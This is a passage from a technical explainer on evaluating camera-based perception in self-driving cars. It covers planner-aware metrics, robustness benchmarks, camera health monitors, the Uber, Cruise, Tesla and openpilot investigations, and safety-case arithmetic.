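The last row is an example of a planner-aware metric, which scores a detection error by how much it changes what the car plans to do. *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (Ivanovic and Pavone, 2021) argues for such metrics because outputs with equal accuracy scores can lead to very different plans. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) presents a metric that compares the probabilities a planner assigns to possible paths when given the true objects with those it assigns when given the detected ones.

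Suppose a planner gives braking a probability of 0.95 when it receives the true objects, but only 0.05 because the detector has missed a pedestrian. The usual measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is then

0.95 × ln(0.95 / 0.05) + 0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.95) = 2.65

If the detector misses a distant parked car but the probabilities stay the same, the divergence is zero. Philion and colleagues picked scenes in which their metric and the standard ones gave conflicting results, and people's judgments matched their metric 79% of the time.

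Schreier and colleagues found that their own planner-based measures predicted collisions less well than ordinary average precision did. They used only one planner and compared paths in a simpler way than Philion and colleagues did. Faults in the planner also distort a planner-aware metric. If the planner ignores pedestrians, a detector can miss them without lowering its score.

NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded drives, checks whether a planned path would hit anything, leave the road or make too little progress. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared NAVSIM scores with performance in simulated driving for eight entire driving systems and found a rank correlation of 0.90. A more traditional measure of exactness, how closely a path matches the human driver's, had no significant correlation with driving performance in a similar set of seven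 systems.

Of NAVSIM's components, progress best predicted how well a system drove (0.83). Collision avoidance was the worst predictor (0.45), partly because all eight systems scored between 97.8% and 99.5% on it. The system with the best collision score ranked third in NAVSIM but fifth in the driving test. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly, but that explanation is doubtful because they also report that the version of the test they used scores speed separately.

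*iPad* (2025) found that, among 20 versions of one driving network, those with better collision scores on recorded drives tended to drive worse in simulation, possibly because recorded traffic doesn't react to the car. Aich and colleagues also found that NAVSIM's score predicted driving less well than their own score did. Scores on recorded data can help researchers choose between systems, but engineers still have to let the car drive, at least in simulation, to find out whether a particular error is tolerable.

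### When a rough position is not enough

Padding that is harmless when a self-driving car brakes can prevent it from overtaking. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide is driving in the middle of the next lane, and both lanes are 12 feet (3.7 metres) wide, so the car's side is 0.9 metres from the lane line. If the detector guarantees an IoU of only 0.5, the box needs 1.8 metres of padding on each side and reaches almost 0.9 metres into the self-driving car's lane. If the self-driving car is 2 metres wide and in the middle of its lane, the box just touches its path, so it would brake for nearly every car it tried to overtake.

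City streets require more precise detection. If two parked cars leave a gap of 3 metres, a 2-metre-wide vehicle has half a metre on each side. With an IoU of at least 0.9, the padding for each parked car is 20 centimetres and the vehicle fits through. If the minimum IoU is 0.7, the padding is 77 centimetres, so the gap appears to be only 1.5 metres wide and the vehicle would wait until a parked car moved.

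Cameras have a similar problem with distance. At 60 mph on a wet road, the stopping distance is 176 metres. With a focal length of 1,500 pixels, a van 2 metres tall is only 17 pixels tall at that distance, and a box that is one pixel too short places the van 11 metres too far away. At 30 metres, the same one-pixel error places it 30 centimetres too far away. A car on a fast road therefore needs very exact boxes to estimate distance even roughly.

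Small errors in position also grow when software uses position to calculate speed. Schreier and colleagues' simulated car estimated another vehicle's speed from how far the centre of its box had moved since the previous frame. At 20 frames per second, a box that wrongly jumps forward by 10 centimetres adds 2 metres per second, or 7 km/h, to the estimate. Averaging over more frames reduces this error but delays the estimate, which leaves the car less time to brake.

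Predicting what people will do requires still more detail. A coarse box around a pedestrian at the kerb doesn't show whether the person is facing the road, and a box around a car doesn't show its indicator. The experiments above provide little evidence about this. In Schreier and colleagues' test, rewarding detectors for exact headings made average precision a slightly worse predictor of driving performance, but the test used one planner in simulated traffic, which is probably easier to predict than real people.

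A car could respond to this uncertainty by keeping wider margins and braking more often. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues distinguish sensing mistakes that affect safety from those that affect only comfort. Needless braking for a padded box would affect only comfort, unless another driver is following closely. But frequent false braking also puts pressure on engineers to make the car slower to react, which contributed to the best-known fatal crash of a self-driving test car.

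### The Uber and Cruise crashes

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was travelling at roughly 70 km/h, so it was about 109 metres from her at that point. By NIST's formula, a car at that speed can stop in about 46 metres on a dry road.

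In the Uber crash, the software kept reclassifying a pedestrian and each time discarded her earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving towards the car's lane. When it finally detected the danger, it held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it was concerned about false alarms. The safety driver was not watching the road.

The object's exact class was unnecessary here, because a record of its positions as it crossed the road would have been enough reason to slow down. The crash therefore supports the case for coarse detection, provided that the car keeps tracking an object when its class changes.

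The Cruise crash in San Francisco in October 2023 is a harder case. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but hit her too, then stopped. Cruise explained in a recall report the following month that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

The car needed to detect that it had hit something, where the impact was, and whether a person was still in front of it or underneath. A rule to stay put after any collision would have required less precise perception, but it would sometimes have left a car stopped in moving traffic.

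Both cars carried lidar and radar as well as cameras, so we can't judge from either crash how well cameras perform alone. The extra sensors detected Herzberg in time, but the software discarded her track and delayed braking.

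## Robustness to bad visibility and unfamiliar scenes

Coarse detection is enough for braking only if it keeps working when fog, glare or dirt degrades the image. Researchers therefore need a way to measure this robustness, and the car needs a way to detect when its cameras are no longer reliable.

### Measuring robustness with damaged images

Nobody can record the same traffic in both clear air and fog. Some datasets were recorded in real fog and snow, but they cover few conditions because recording and labelling them is expensive, as Beemelmanns and colleagues point out in *Towards Trustworthy and Explainable AI for Perception Models*. They also often use different sensors from the standard datasets, so a lower score on them may have causes other than the weather.

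Corruption benchmarks use software to degrade clean recordings. The traffic and labels stay the same, so any drop in score comes from the corruption. RoboBEV, a benchmark for cars with several cameras, applies eight kinds of corruption to nuScenes images at three levels of severity. MultiCorrupt does the same with ten kinds for camera and lidar data, including fog, snow, darkness, missing cameras, and faults specific to cars with several sensors, such as misalignment between camera and lidar.

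Beemelmanns and colleagues compare each detector with a baseline detector. For corruption c, the relative score is

RRA_c = Σ NDS_c,s / Σ NDS_baseline,c,s − 1

where NDS is the nuScenes detection score and both sums run over the three severities s. Suppose the baseline scores 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40 in light, moderate and heavy fog, and another detector scores 0.63, 0.54 and 0.48. The sums are 1.50 and 1.65, so the second detector gets +10%. Averaging over all the corruptions gives its overall relative robustness.

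A detector can have a positive RRA even if bad weather harms it as much as the baseline. For example, a detector that scores 10% higher than the baseline in clear weather, and loses the same share of its score in fog, has an RRA of +10%. Dividing 1 + RRA by the ratio of the detector's clean score to the baseline's separates the two effects. The result is the share of its clean score that the detector keeps, relative to the share that the baseline keeps.

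Camera-only results vary widely with the kind of image degradation. Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, degraded KITTI images in twelve ways, increasing the severity from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and ran a general-purpose camera detector on them. Fog, rain, snow, low light, motion blur, image compression and a partly blocked lens each cut the detector's mean average precision by more than a fifth at some severity. Glare, poor focus, sensor noise, wrong exposure and darkened image corners did not cause a drop that large at any severity. This is weak evidence about how dangerous glare is, because a patch of glare that hides the car ahead barely changes an average over thousands of objects.

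The benchmark's corrupted images still show familiar streets and add no new kinds of object, so a detector can keep its score in simulated snow but miss an overturned lorry.

### How much fog a detector should cope with

A corruption benchmark ranks detectors but doesn't set a passing score. Hu, Salay and Czarnecki propose requiring a system to cope with any change to the image that leaves people able to see the object.

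Testers could apply this by showing people pictures of a pedestrian in thicker and thicker fog and recording when they start to miss the pedestrian. If people still see the pedestrian up to a severity of 0.6, a detector that fails at 0.4 doesn't meet the requirement, while one that fails at 0.7 does. This avoids the problem Salay and colleagues found with ordinary specifications, which is that someone has to define what a pedestrian looks like. The same idea applies to unfamiliar scenes. People can see that an overturned lorry blocks the road even if they have never seen one before, so a detector should report it too.

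The result depends on how the testers set up the comparison, because someone who studies a photograph for ten seconds will find pedestrians that a driver glancing at the road would miss. Meeting the requirement also doesn't make a car safe in fog too thick for people. A careful driver slows down in such fog, and a car can do the same only if it can estimate how far its cameras can see.

### Whether robustness costs precision

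Engineers might have to accept a less accurate detector to get a more robust one. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras and colleagues prove that this tradeoff can exist, using an example with one strongly predictive feature and many weakly predictive ones.

Suppose a network classifies images as "van" (+1) or "no van" (−1). One strong clue equals the right answer 95% of the time. Another 100 weak clues each average 0.3 in the direction of the right answer, with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak clue has the right sign only 62% of the time, but the mean of all 100 has a standard deviation of 0.1, so it has the right sign 99.9% of the time.

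Now suppose an attacker shifts every clue by 0.6 towards the wrong answer. The weak clues then average 0.3 in the wrong direction, and their mean is wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong clue, when it is right, drops from 1 to 0.4 but still points the right way. A network that uses the weak clues is almost perfect on ordinary images and almost always wrong on shifted ones, while a network that uses only the strong clue gets 95% on both. Tsipras and colleagues prove that every network faces this trade-off. With these numbers, a network that is wrong on 0.1% of ordinary images can be right on at most about 2% of shifted ones.

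The proof assumes an attacker who changes each clue in the most harmful direction. Fog's effects aren't chosen to be as harmful as possible, so the theorem doesn't establish that robustness to weather must reduce accuracy.

Beemelmanns and colleagues at Aachen ran an experiment that is closer to driving. They trained each of six camera-lidar detectors twice, once normally and once with masking, which randomly withholds all the camera data or all the lidar data so that the detector has to learn to work with either sensor alone. Each table cell shows the result of normal training followed by the result with masking. The last column is calculated from the published scores.

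| Detector | Clean score | Relative robustness | Share of clean score kept, relative to the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMT | 0.719 → 0.729 | +0.9% → +7.2% | +0.2% → +5.0% |
| SparseFusion | 0.732 → 0.733 | +3.0% → +5.0% | +0.5% → +2.3% |
| IS-Fusion | 0.725 → 0.737 | +0.8% → +2.7% | −0.8% → −0.5% |
| DeepInteraction | 0.691 → 0.706 | −7.2% → −1.2% | −4.1% → −0.1% |
| TransFusion | 0.708 → 0.705 | −1.7% → −2.0% | −0.9% → −0.7% |
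| BEVFusion (baseline) | 0.714 → 0.687 | 0 → −5.5% | 0 → −1.8% |

Masking raised both the clean score and the relative robustness of four detectors, including CMT, and lowered both for TransFusion and BEVFusion. This pattern comes partly from the formula for relative robustness, in which a lower clean score also lowers the result. About two thirds of BEVFusion's loss of robustness comes from its lower clean score. CMT's gain in robustness is mostly real, because CMT also keeps a larger share of its clean score in the robustness tests.

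The experiment doesn't show why masking helped one design and hurt another. CMT may handle gaps better because it gathers information for each candidate object from whatever camera and lidar patches are available. BEVFusion merges two complete overhead maps, so a blank map may disrupt it more.

Masking improved CMT most when the lidar had fewer beams (from 9% to 19% above the baseline) and when sensors were misaligned (from 6% to 17% above). In darkness and excess brightness, which mainly affect cameras, CMT started about 5% below the baseline, and masking only brought it to 0.1% below in darkness and 1.1% below in excess brightness. The table gives no range over repeated training runs, so small differences could be due to chance. The results show that robustness doesn't have to reduce accuracy, but engineers have to test each design, and a camera-only car has no second kind of sensor to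 mask.

### Noticing that a camera is failing

Even a robust detector eventually fails in thick enough fog, so the car needs a monitor that raises an alarm first. Aher trained a network to do this from a single camera image. It estimates the severity s_i, between 0 and 1, of each of the twelve kinds of degradation and combines them into a health index:

H = Π (1 − s_i)^(k_i)

Aher set higher exponents k_i for more dangerous problems, such as 1.84 for a blocked lens, 1.65 for glare and 1.30 for fog, compared with 0.76 for compression. Fog with a severity of 0.3 gives a health of 0.7^1.30 = 0.63, and a lens blockage of the same severity gives 0.52. If both occur together, health falls to 0.33. Multiplying the terms, rather than averaging them, keeps good scores on other terms from hiding one severe fault. Aher calls a camera healthy at 0.9 or above and critical below 0.6, when the car might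 stop or ask the driver to take over.

The training images had artificial damage of known severity, so the correct health value was also known. On similar test images, the network's estimate was off by 0.064 on average. Aher then found that health fell below 0.8 before the detector lost a fifth of its mean average precision, for all seven kinds of damage that caused such a loss. The average gap between the two points was 0.47 on the severity scale.

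| Degradation | Severity gap between warning and detector failure |
|---|---|
| Compression | 0.90 |
| Snow | 0.70 |
| Fog | 0.50 |
| Blocked lens | 0.50 |
| Rain | 0.30 |
| Low light | 0.30 |
| Motion blur | 0.10 |

The detector's confidence gave no advance warning. A general measure of how much an image differed from clean images did give advance warning, but its average gap was only 0.19.

How much time these gaps give the car depends on how fast the fog thickens. A gap of 0.5 gives the car five minutes if fog thickens steadily from nothing to the maximum over ten minutes, but only one second if the car drives into a fog bank and the same change takes two seconds.

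The longest gap, 0.90, also seems to include a false alarm. It is possible only if the monitor raised the alarm at a severity of 0.1 or less, but at 0.1 the formula gives a health of 0.92 for compression, well above the alarm threshold. The monitor also raised alarms for the five kinds of damage that never made the detector fail. Aher warns that too many false alarms would make drivers distrust the system, but the tests don't measure how often clean images trigger one.

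Glare is among those five, so the experiment can't show that the monitor warns of glare before it causes a failure. Airborne dust is not among the twelve kinds of damage. Without further training, the monitor identified real fog, rain and snow in photographs from another dataset with a balanced accuracy of 84.2%. Nobody had measured the true health of the cameras that took those photographs, so this result is stronger evidence that the monitor recognizes weather than that its health scores are accurate. The monitor takes 2.3 milliseconds per image on a powerful graphics processor, which is fast enough for a car.

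### The US inquiry into Tesla

Tesla's cars already have a monitor of this kind, and US investigators suspect that it often fails. In October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary inquiry into FSD after four reported crashes in poor visibility. In March 2026, the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002. According to Electrek (2026), this is the last stage before NHTSA closes a case or pushes for a recall.

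The inquiry covers an estimated 3,203,754 Teslas. The nine crashes happened in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One was fatal and another caused an injury. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related. The count may be too low, because Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all FSD crashes consistently.

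NHTSA suspects that the software fails to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warns the driver too late or not at all. This is a narrower allegation than that the cameras are not good enough.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, and Tesla submitted its crash report on 27 June 2024. Tesla began developing the update to the monitor the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. When NHTSA closed the preliminary inquiry in March 2026, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

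NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks Tesla for the greatest distance at which its system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. These distances determine how fast the car can safely drive. By the NIST formula, a car travelling at 60 mph on a dry road needs 77 metres to stop. If fog cuts its detection range to 50 metres, it has to slow to 46 mph. A camera-only car can therefore drive safely in fog without seeing through it, but it has to determine its current detection range and slow down accordingly.

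NHTSA also wants to know how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility once it appears, how soon an alert follows, and how much time passes between the alert and FSD switching off. At 60 mph, a car travels about 27 metres during one second of warning.

NHTSA also asks about the balance between missed problems and false alarms. It requests the number of correct and false alarms from two versions of the monitor, and asks whether changes meant to reduce needless braking in poor visibility made the system miss more real hazards. In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asks why, and what testing Tesla did of the effect on drivers.

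In one request, NHTSA asks for emails, meeting notes, safety assessments and test records related to "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that Tesla submitted during the preliminary inquiry. The agency considers the document relevant to changes in the monitor and to what Tesla understood about the limits of driving by camera alone. NHTSA does not describe the document's contents, and the title alone doesn't establish that Tesla's engineers thought radar would have prevented these crashes.

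According to NHTSA's summary, Tesla claimed on an April 2025 earnings call that its "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation that glare causes. This would not help with fog or dust, which block light before it reaches the camera.

Tesla's marketing goes further. The company has posted that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and its chief executive, Elon Musk, has posted that it "can operate in all conditions". NHTSA asks whether these and other statements match what the system can do. This matters for safety because drivers who believe such claims have less reason to take over in fog.

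Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on the radar document, the alerts and the individual crashes. No recall or closure of the case has been reported since.

### The inquiry into openpilot

In September 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into comma.ai, which sells a device that owners install in an ordinary car to run its openpilot software. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports five crashes in which cars with these devices hit stopped or slow vehicles in their own lane. Two of the crashes killed three people in total, and four of the five injured another 11. The inquiry covers about 30,000 devices.

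The cause is still uncertain. NHTSA has confirmed that the system was on or engaged in several of the crashes, and its early view is that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to" the vehicles ahead. This does not specify whether perception missed them or a later stage failed to brake. In one fatal crash, a Toyota hit a stopped emergency vehicle on a highway in Louisiana, and comma.ai reported that the device seemed to have been running third-party software. If so, investigators may learn little from the crash about the company's own version.

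This inquiry is still at the preliminary stage, which the Tesla case has passed. It also has a different focus, since NHTSA's early finding concerns the response to vehicles in the lane rather than warnings about poor visibility.

### Adding radar or lidar

Radio waves pass through fog and dust that scatter visible light, and glare doesn't affect them. The case for adding radar to a camera-only car therefore seems strong in the conditions NHTSA is investigating. Electrek reports that Tesla removed radar in 2021 against the advice of its engineers, who warned that conditions around the car could interfere with cameras.

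In a post quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, Musk argued that cameras had become so good that radar made the combined signal noisier. He also noted that humans drive with eyes and biological neural networks.

The argument about noise can be right, because a second sensor helps when the software weights each sensor by its current accuracy but may make the estimate worse when the weights are wrong. Suppose a camera's distance estimate is typically off by 1 metre and a radar's by 4 metres, and the errors are independent. If the software simply averages the two estimates, the typical error is √(0.5² × 1² + 0.5² × 4²) = 2.1 metres, about twice that of the camera alone. With the correct weights, the error is 0.97 metres, slightly smaller than the camera's. When fog makes the camera less accurate than the radar, the correct weights favour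 the radar.

If human eyes are enough for driving, a camera-only system should at least meet the requirement of Hu, Salay and Czarnecki. It should also notice when it can't see and slow down, as careful drivers do, an ability that NHTSA doubts.

*Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence on how often lidar finds what a camera misses. The researchers ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same nuScenes scenes and recorded which detectors found each of 187,544 labelled objects.

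| Objects | Both | Camera only | Lidar only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37.8% | 8.6% | 22.4% | 31.2% |
| Cars | 52.1% | 5.3% | 19.6% | 23.0% |
| Trucks | 46.5% | 2.9% | 24.2% | 26.4% |
| Pedestrians | 28.4% | 13.7% | 20.8% | 37.1% |
| Traffic cones | 30.2% | 16.8% | 14.3% | 38.7% |
| Within 10 m | 70.9% | 10.4% | 13.5% | 5.2% |
| 10 to 30 m | 46.2% | 11.3% | 22.8% | 19.7% |
| 30 to 50 m | 30.2% | 7.7% | 26.9% | 35.2% |
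| Beyond 50 m | 19.1% | 3.8% | 18.8% | 58.3% |

The camera detector found 46% of the objects, and the camera and lidar detectors together found 69%. Lidar's advantage was largest between 30 and 50 metres, a range that matters for braking in a city. But the camera also found many objects that lidar missed, and it found more traffic cones overall. Small objects reflect few laser pulses, so lidar gets little data on them beyond the shortest distances.

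The camera and lidar detectors' misses were not independent. Within 10 metres, the camera detector missed 18.7% of objects and the lidar detector missed 15.6%. If the misses had been independent, the detectors would both have missed 2.9% of objects, but they both missed 5.2%. As with Mobileye's two channels, multiplying the failure rates would overstate the safety of the combination.

The table probably exaggerates how many objects the camera failed to see. Cao and colleagues counted an object as found only if the predicted and true boxes, seen from above, had an IoU above 0.3. By that rule, a half-metre-square pedestrian box placed 27 centimetres too far away counts as a miss. Cameras estimate distance less exactly than lidar, so some of these misses may be rough detections that a safety margin would cover. The camera detector also had a lower mean average precision on the standard benchmark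 than the lidar detector, 55.0% compared with 65.5%. With weaker camera detectors, the percentages changed, but a pedestrian was still more likely than a car to be found only by the camera.

Cao and colleagues did not analyse weather or lighting, so their results don't show what lidar adds in fog or glare. Lidar also uses light, so fog and snow interfere with it too, which is why MultiCorrupt applies them to both cameras and lidar.

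Adding sensors means engineers have to keep them aligned and synchronised, and a detector that depends on two sensors can get worse when either fails. Beemelmanns and colleagues switched off the cameras in their test car partly to avoid synchronising and calibrating them with the lidar. Detectors that combine sensors also don't always rely on the more reliable one. When Cao and colleagues gave four such detectors a map of where each sensor tends to be reliable, mean average precision rose by 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points. The detectors that already adjusted how much they relied on each sensor gained least.

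A second sensor can also help a car detect that its cameras are failing. A camera-only monitor has to judge the image from the image itself. If radar detects a large object 60 metres ahead and the cameras show an empty road, the disagreement is a reason to slow down before the software determines which is right. Some of these disagreements will be false alarms, since a metal sign or a bridge can also reflect radar strongly. Neither Cao and colleagues nor Beemelmanns and colleagues tested radar, so we can't tell from their results how many of the nine Tesla crashes it would have prevented.

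## Combining the evidence in a safety case

Road miles, uncertainty estimates, saliency maps and fog tests support different claims about a camera-based car, and none is enough alone. A safety case combines them into a structured argument that the car is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Engineers start with a claim about the whole car and split it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to test.

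### From crash rates to missed frames

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier template that doesn't explain how a detector's recognition rate affects the car's crash rate. One of the template's sample claims limits the car to 89 crashes per million miles, and another is that a detector recognises traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them.

To close this gap, they calculate a separate limit for each dangerous situation:

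crash probability ≤ exposure × misperception rate × crash rate

For each situation, engineers multiply exposure (how often the situation arises) by the misperception rate (how often perception then fails in a harmful way) and the crash rate (how often such a failure ends in a crash). They add up the results and include an allowance for situations they have not listed. A US catalogue of pre-crash situations covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, so the allowance could start from the remaining 0.6% if self-driving cars crash in the same situations as human drivers.

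In the paper's worked example, a car with a lidar detector approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h. The detector processes ten frames per second, and losing braking for about half a second, or five frames, can cause a crash. The tracker drops a car only after nine missed frames in a row, so a crash takes at least 14 missed frames out of at most 55 in the approach. The researchers measured the miss rate on lidar frames from KITTI and added a margin for sampling error.

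| Scenes | Frames tested | Measured miss rate | Miss rate with margin | Probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncrowded | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 1.15 × 10^-5 |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 2.06 × 10^-3 |

Weighted by how common each kind of scene is, the probability of failure is about 10^-4 per approach. The paper assumes one approach every 500 metres and a crash after every such failure, which gives an upper limit of 2.2 × 10^-7 on the probability of a crash per frame. The car covers 1.11 metres per frame, so this limit is equivalent to one crash every 5,000 km. The true rate may be far lower, since both assumptions are cautious.

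Crowded scenes contribute 89% of this limit, even though the detector missed slightly fewer cars in them, because a sample of 67 crowded frames leaves a wide margin of error. With 1,479 crowded frames and the same measured miss rate, the limit would fall by a factor of more than eight, so engineers should collect more crowded scenes next.

The calculation also treats misses in successive frames as independent. Salay and colleagues concede that this assumption fails for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it. If one stopped car in 10,000 were that unusual, it would double the limit.

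### A worked argument for pedestrians

The same approach works for a camera-based pedestrian detector. Suppose a driverless car uses only cameras and drives on dry city streets at up to 50 km/h. The top claim is that the car detects pedestrians in its path in time. The rates below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

The safety case must first define "in time" numerically. Czarnecki and Salay recommend specifying a detection range, a limit on uncertainty and a time limit for each kind of scenario. With a one-second reaction time, the car needs 27 metres to stop. If a pedestrian comes into view 40 metres ahead, the car has 13 metres to spare, which it covers in 0.9 seconds, so a miss that lasts longer is hazardous.

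Suppose the car has to brake for a pedestrian once every 100 miles, and the detector has a hazardous miss in one of every 1,000 of these encounters. Hazardous misses then occur at a rate of 10^-2 × 10^-3 = 10^-5 per mile. If a runtime monitor catches 90% of them early enough for the car to stop, the rate falls to 10^-6 per mile.

| Sub-claim | Evidence that could support it | What could undermine it |
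|---|---|---|
| Engineers have listed the dangerous kinds of encounter | Crash records, hazard analysis, recorded drives | A kind of encounter nobody thought of |
| The car has to brake for a pedestrian at most once per 100 miles | Recorded drives on the same streets | A new route or a street festival |
| At most one encounter in 1,000 has a hazardous miss | Labelled video, analysed separately for darkness, crowds and partly hidden people | Test scenes too similar to the training scenes |
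| A rough box is enough for the car to brake | A perception contract, and driving tests with displaced boxes | A new planner |
| The monitor catches at least 90% of hazardous misses | Recorded misses that engineers did not use to tune it | A retrained detector that fails in new ways |

Saliency maps and concept analysis can suggest which conditions to test, but they don't directly support any of these rates. If a faithful map indicates that the detector relies on the kerb to find pedestrians, engineers can add "pedestrian far from a kerb" to the conditions in the third row and measure the miss rate there. Calibrated confidence scores can help the tracker identify reliable boxes, but they provide no information about pedestrians for whom the detector produced no box.

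Splitting the claim reduces the driving only if encounters can be created faster than they occur in ordinary driving, for example with dummies on a test track. Showing that at most one encounter in 1,000 has a hazardous miss takes about 3,000 encounters without one, by the same zero-failure rule as for road deaths. At one encounter per 100 miles, that is 300,000 miles of ordinary driving, the same distance needed to test the rate of 10^-5 per mile directly.

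Overall confidence also falls as a safety case combines more claims. If engineers show three rates with 95% confidence each, their confidence that all three hold may be as low as 85%. To keep 95% overall, they need about 98.3% for each, which raises the required number of encounters from 3,000 to about 4,100. Salay and colleagues list the systematic treatment of confidence as future work.

### Looking for holes in the argument

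Abrecht and colleagues list 14 safety concerns that can be used to search for weaknesses in such an argument. The concerns fall into four groups: the open world, the data, the network itself, and its evaluation. A concern creates a weakness in the network, and a particular condition triggers that weakness and makes the output wrong, possibly endangering someone. For example, the network may misread a new stop sign if the training data contained no example of it. If it mistakes the sign for a different one that also requires stopping, the car still stops.

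Tracing the cause of a miss matters because different causes can need different remedies. If a detector misses a wheelchair user because it was trained on too few examples, adding more should help. If it misses a person in one frame but finds them in the next, the network is brittle, and a second sensor may help more.

The evidence can also be flawed. Suppose the 3,000 encounters include frames from streets where the company also collected training images. The detector may have learned those streets, so its miss rate there would be lower than on unfamiliar streets. The Cityscapes dataset avoids this problem by assigning each city to either training or testing. A separate test set can still become less reliable if engineers test every new version on it and keep whichever scores best.

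### Testing the monitor

The monitor in the example only has to catch 90% of hazardous misses, which seems easier to show than a failure rate of one in a million miles. If a monitor catches a share r of failures, the probability that it catches n independent failures in a row is r^n. For r = 0.9, this probability falls below 5% at n = 29, so if a monitor catches all 29 of 29 independent recorded failures, we can say with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90% of such failures.

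| Share to show | Recorded failures needed, all caught | Driving needed to collect them | Hazardous misses left per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 2.9 million miles | 10^-6 |
| 97% | 99 | 9.9 million miles | 3 × 10^-7 |
| 99% | 299 | 30 million miles | 10^-7 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 300 million miles | 10^-8 |

The third column assumes one detector failure per 100,000 miles. Its last entry equals the 300 million failure-free miles needed to show a rate of 10^-8 per mile directly. Testing the monitor requires these rare detector failures, so if they have to come from ordinary driving, the monitor saves almost no test miles.

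Even a monitor that catches 90% of misses may not be good enough. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 93 pedestrian injury crashes in 271 million miles, or 3.4 × 10^-7 per mile. If every uncaught miss injured a pedestrian, the car in the example would injure pedestrians about three times as often as human drivers do. To match human drivers, the monitor would have to catch about 97% of misses, and even that would leave no allowance for crashes with other causes.

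To pass reliably, a monitor also has to be much better than the claim requires. One that catches 99% of failures has only a 75% chance of catching 29 out of 29. If it misses one, the company needs 46 failures in total, with no other misses. When engineers retrain the detector, it may no longer fail on the old recordings, so the company may have to collect some new failures.

### The cost of false alarms

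Suppose the monitor checks the scene once per second and gives a false alarm in one check out of 1,000. At 30 mph, it makes 120 checks per mile, so it gives a false alarm about every eight miles. It catches a hazardous miss once every 110,000 miles, so there are about 13,000 false alarms for each miss it catches.

If the car brakes hard at every alarm, some false alarms will cause rear-end crashes. If more than one in 13,000 false alarms causes a crash as bad as the ones the monitor prevents, the car would be safer without the monitor. A milder response, such as slowing gently, lowers this risk but leaves less time to stop when the alarm is real.

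False alarms are easy to measure because ordinary driving produces them. Showing that they occur less than once per 1,000 miles takes 3,000 miles without any. The company has to measure the detection rate and the false-alarm rate at the same alarm threshold, because a monitor might reach 90% detection only at a sensitive setting and have few false alarms only at a tolerant one.

### When simulated failures can replace real ones

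Simulated failures work well for testing how the car responds to a miss, because the reason for the miss doesn't matter in this test. Engineers can delete a pedestrian from the detector's output and record whether the car still stops after an alarm. Salay and colleagues propose inserting random misses into simulated drives in the same way to estimate how many end in a crash.

Deleting a pedestrian's bounding box from the detector's output doesn't test whether a monitor detects misses if the monitor reads the image or the network's activations, because both come from a case where the detector found the pedestrian. The test needs images that make the detector fail. Simulated images are suitable only if the monitor responds to them as it does to real failures with the same cause.

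Engineers can compare the monitor's results on simulated and real failures, but the comparison is weak when there are few real failures. If the monitor catches 95% of simulated failures and 28 of 30 real ones, the two results agree, but 28 out of 30 is compatible with any true rate from about 78% to 99%. On the simulated side, 3,000 small variations of one crossing don't count as 3,000 independent failures. Tests with dummies on a track are a useful compromise because the camera and the light are real, although the variety of people and streets is limited.

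### What the technical standards ask

Three standards shape how companies build these arguments. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers dangers that arise when nothing is broken, such as a working camera network that misses a pedestrian in low sun. According to Abrecht and colleagues, the standard requires companies to validate that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and to monitor the system in the field to check that estimate and find new risks. The company has to define and justify what is acceptable.

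ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies this approach to AI in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements for the AI component, the quality of its data, the analysis of its errors, the argument that it is safe, and monitoring in use. Abrecht and colleagues' list of concerns draws on earlier work that helped inspire the specification.

UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case, lists topics the case must address, including perception and machine learning, and calls for independent assessment.

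None of the three sets a maximum miss rate for pedestrians or requires a particular method for estimating uncertainty or explaining outputs. A company can use an ensemble or a saliency map as evidence, but has to argue why it is relevant.

### The new United Nations and European rules

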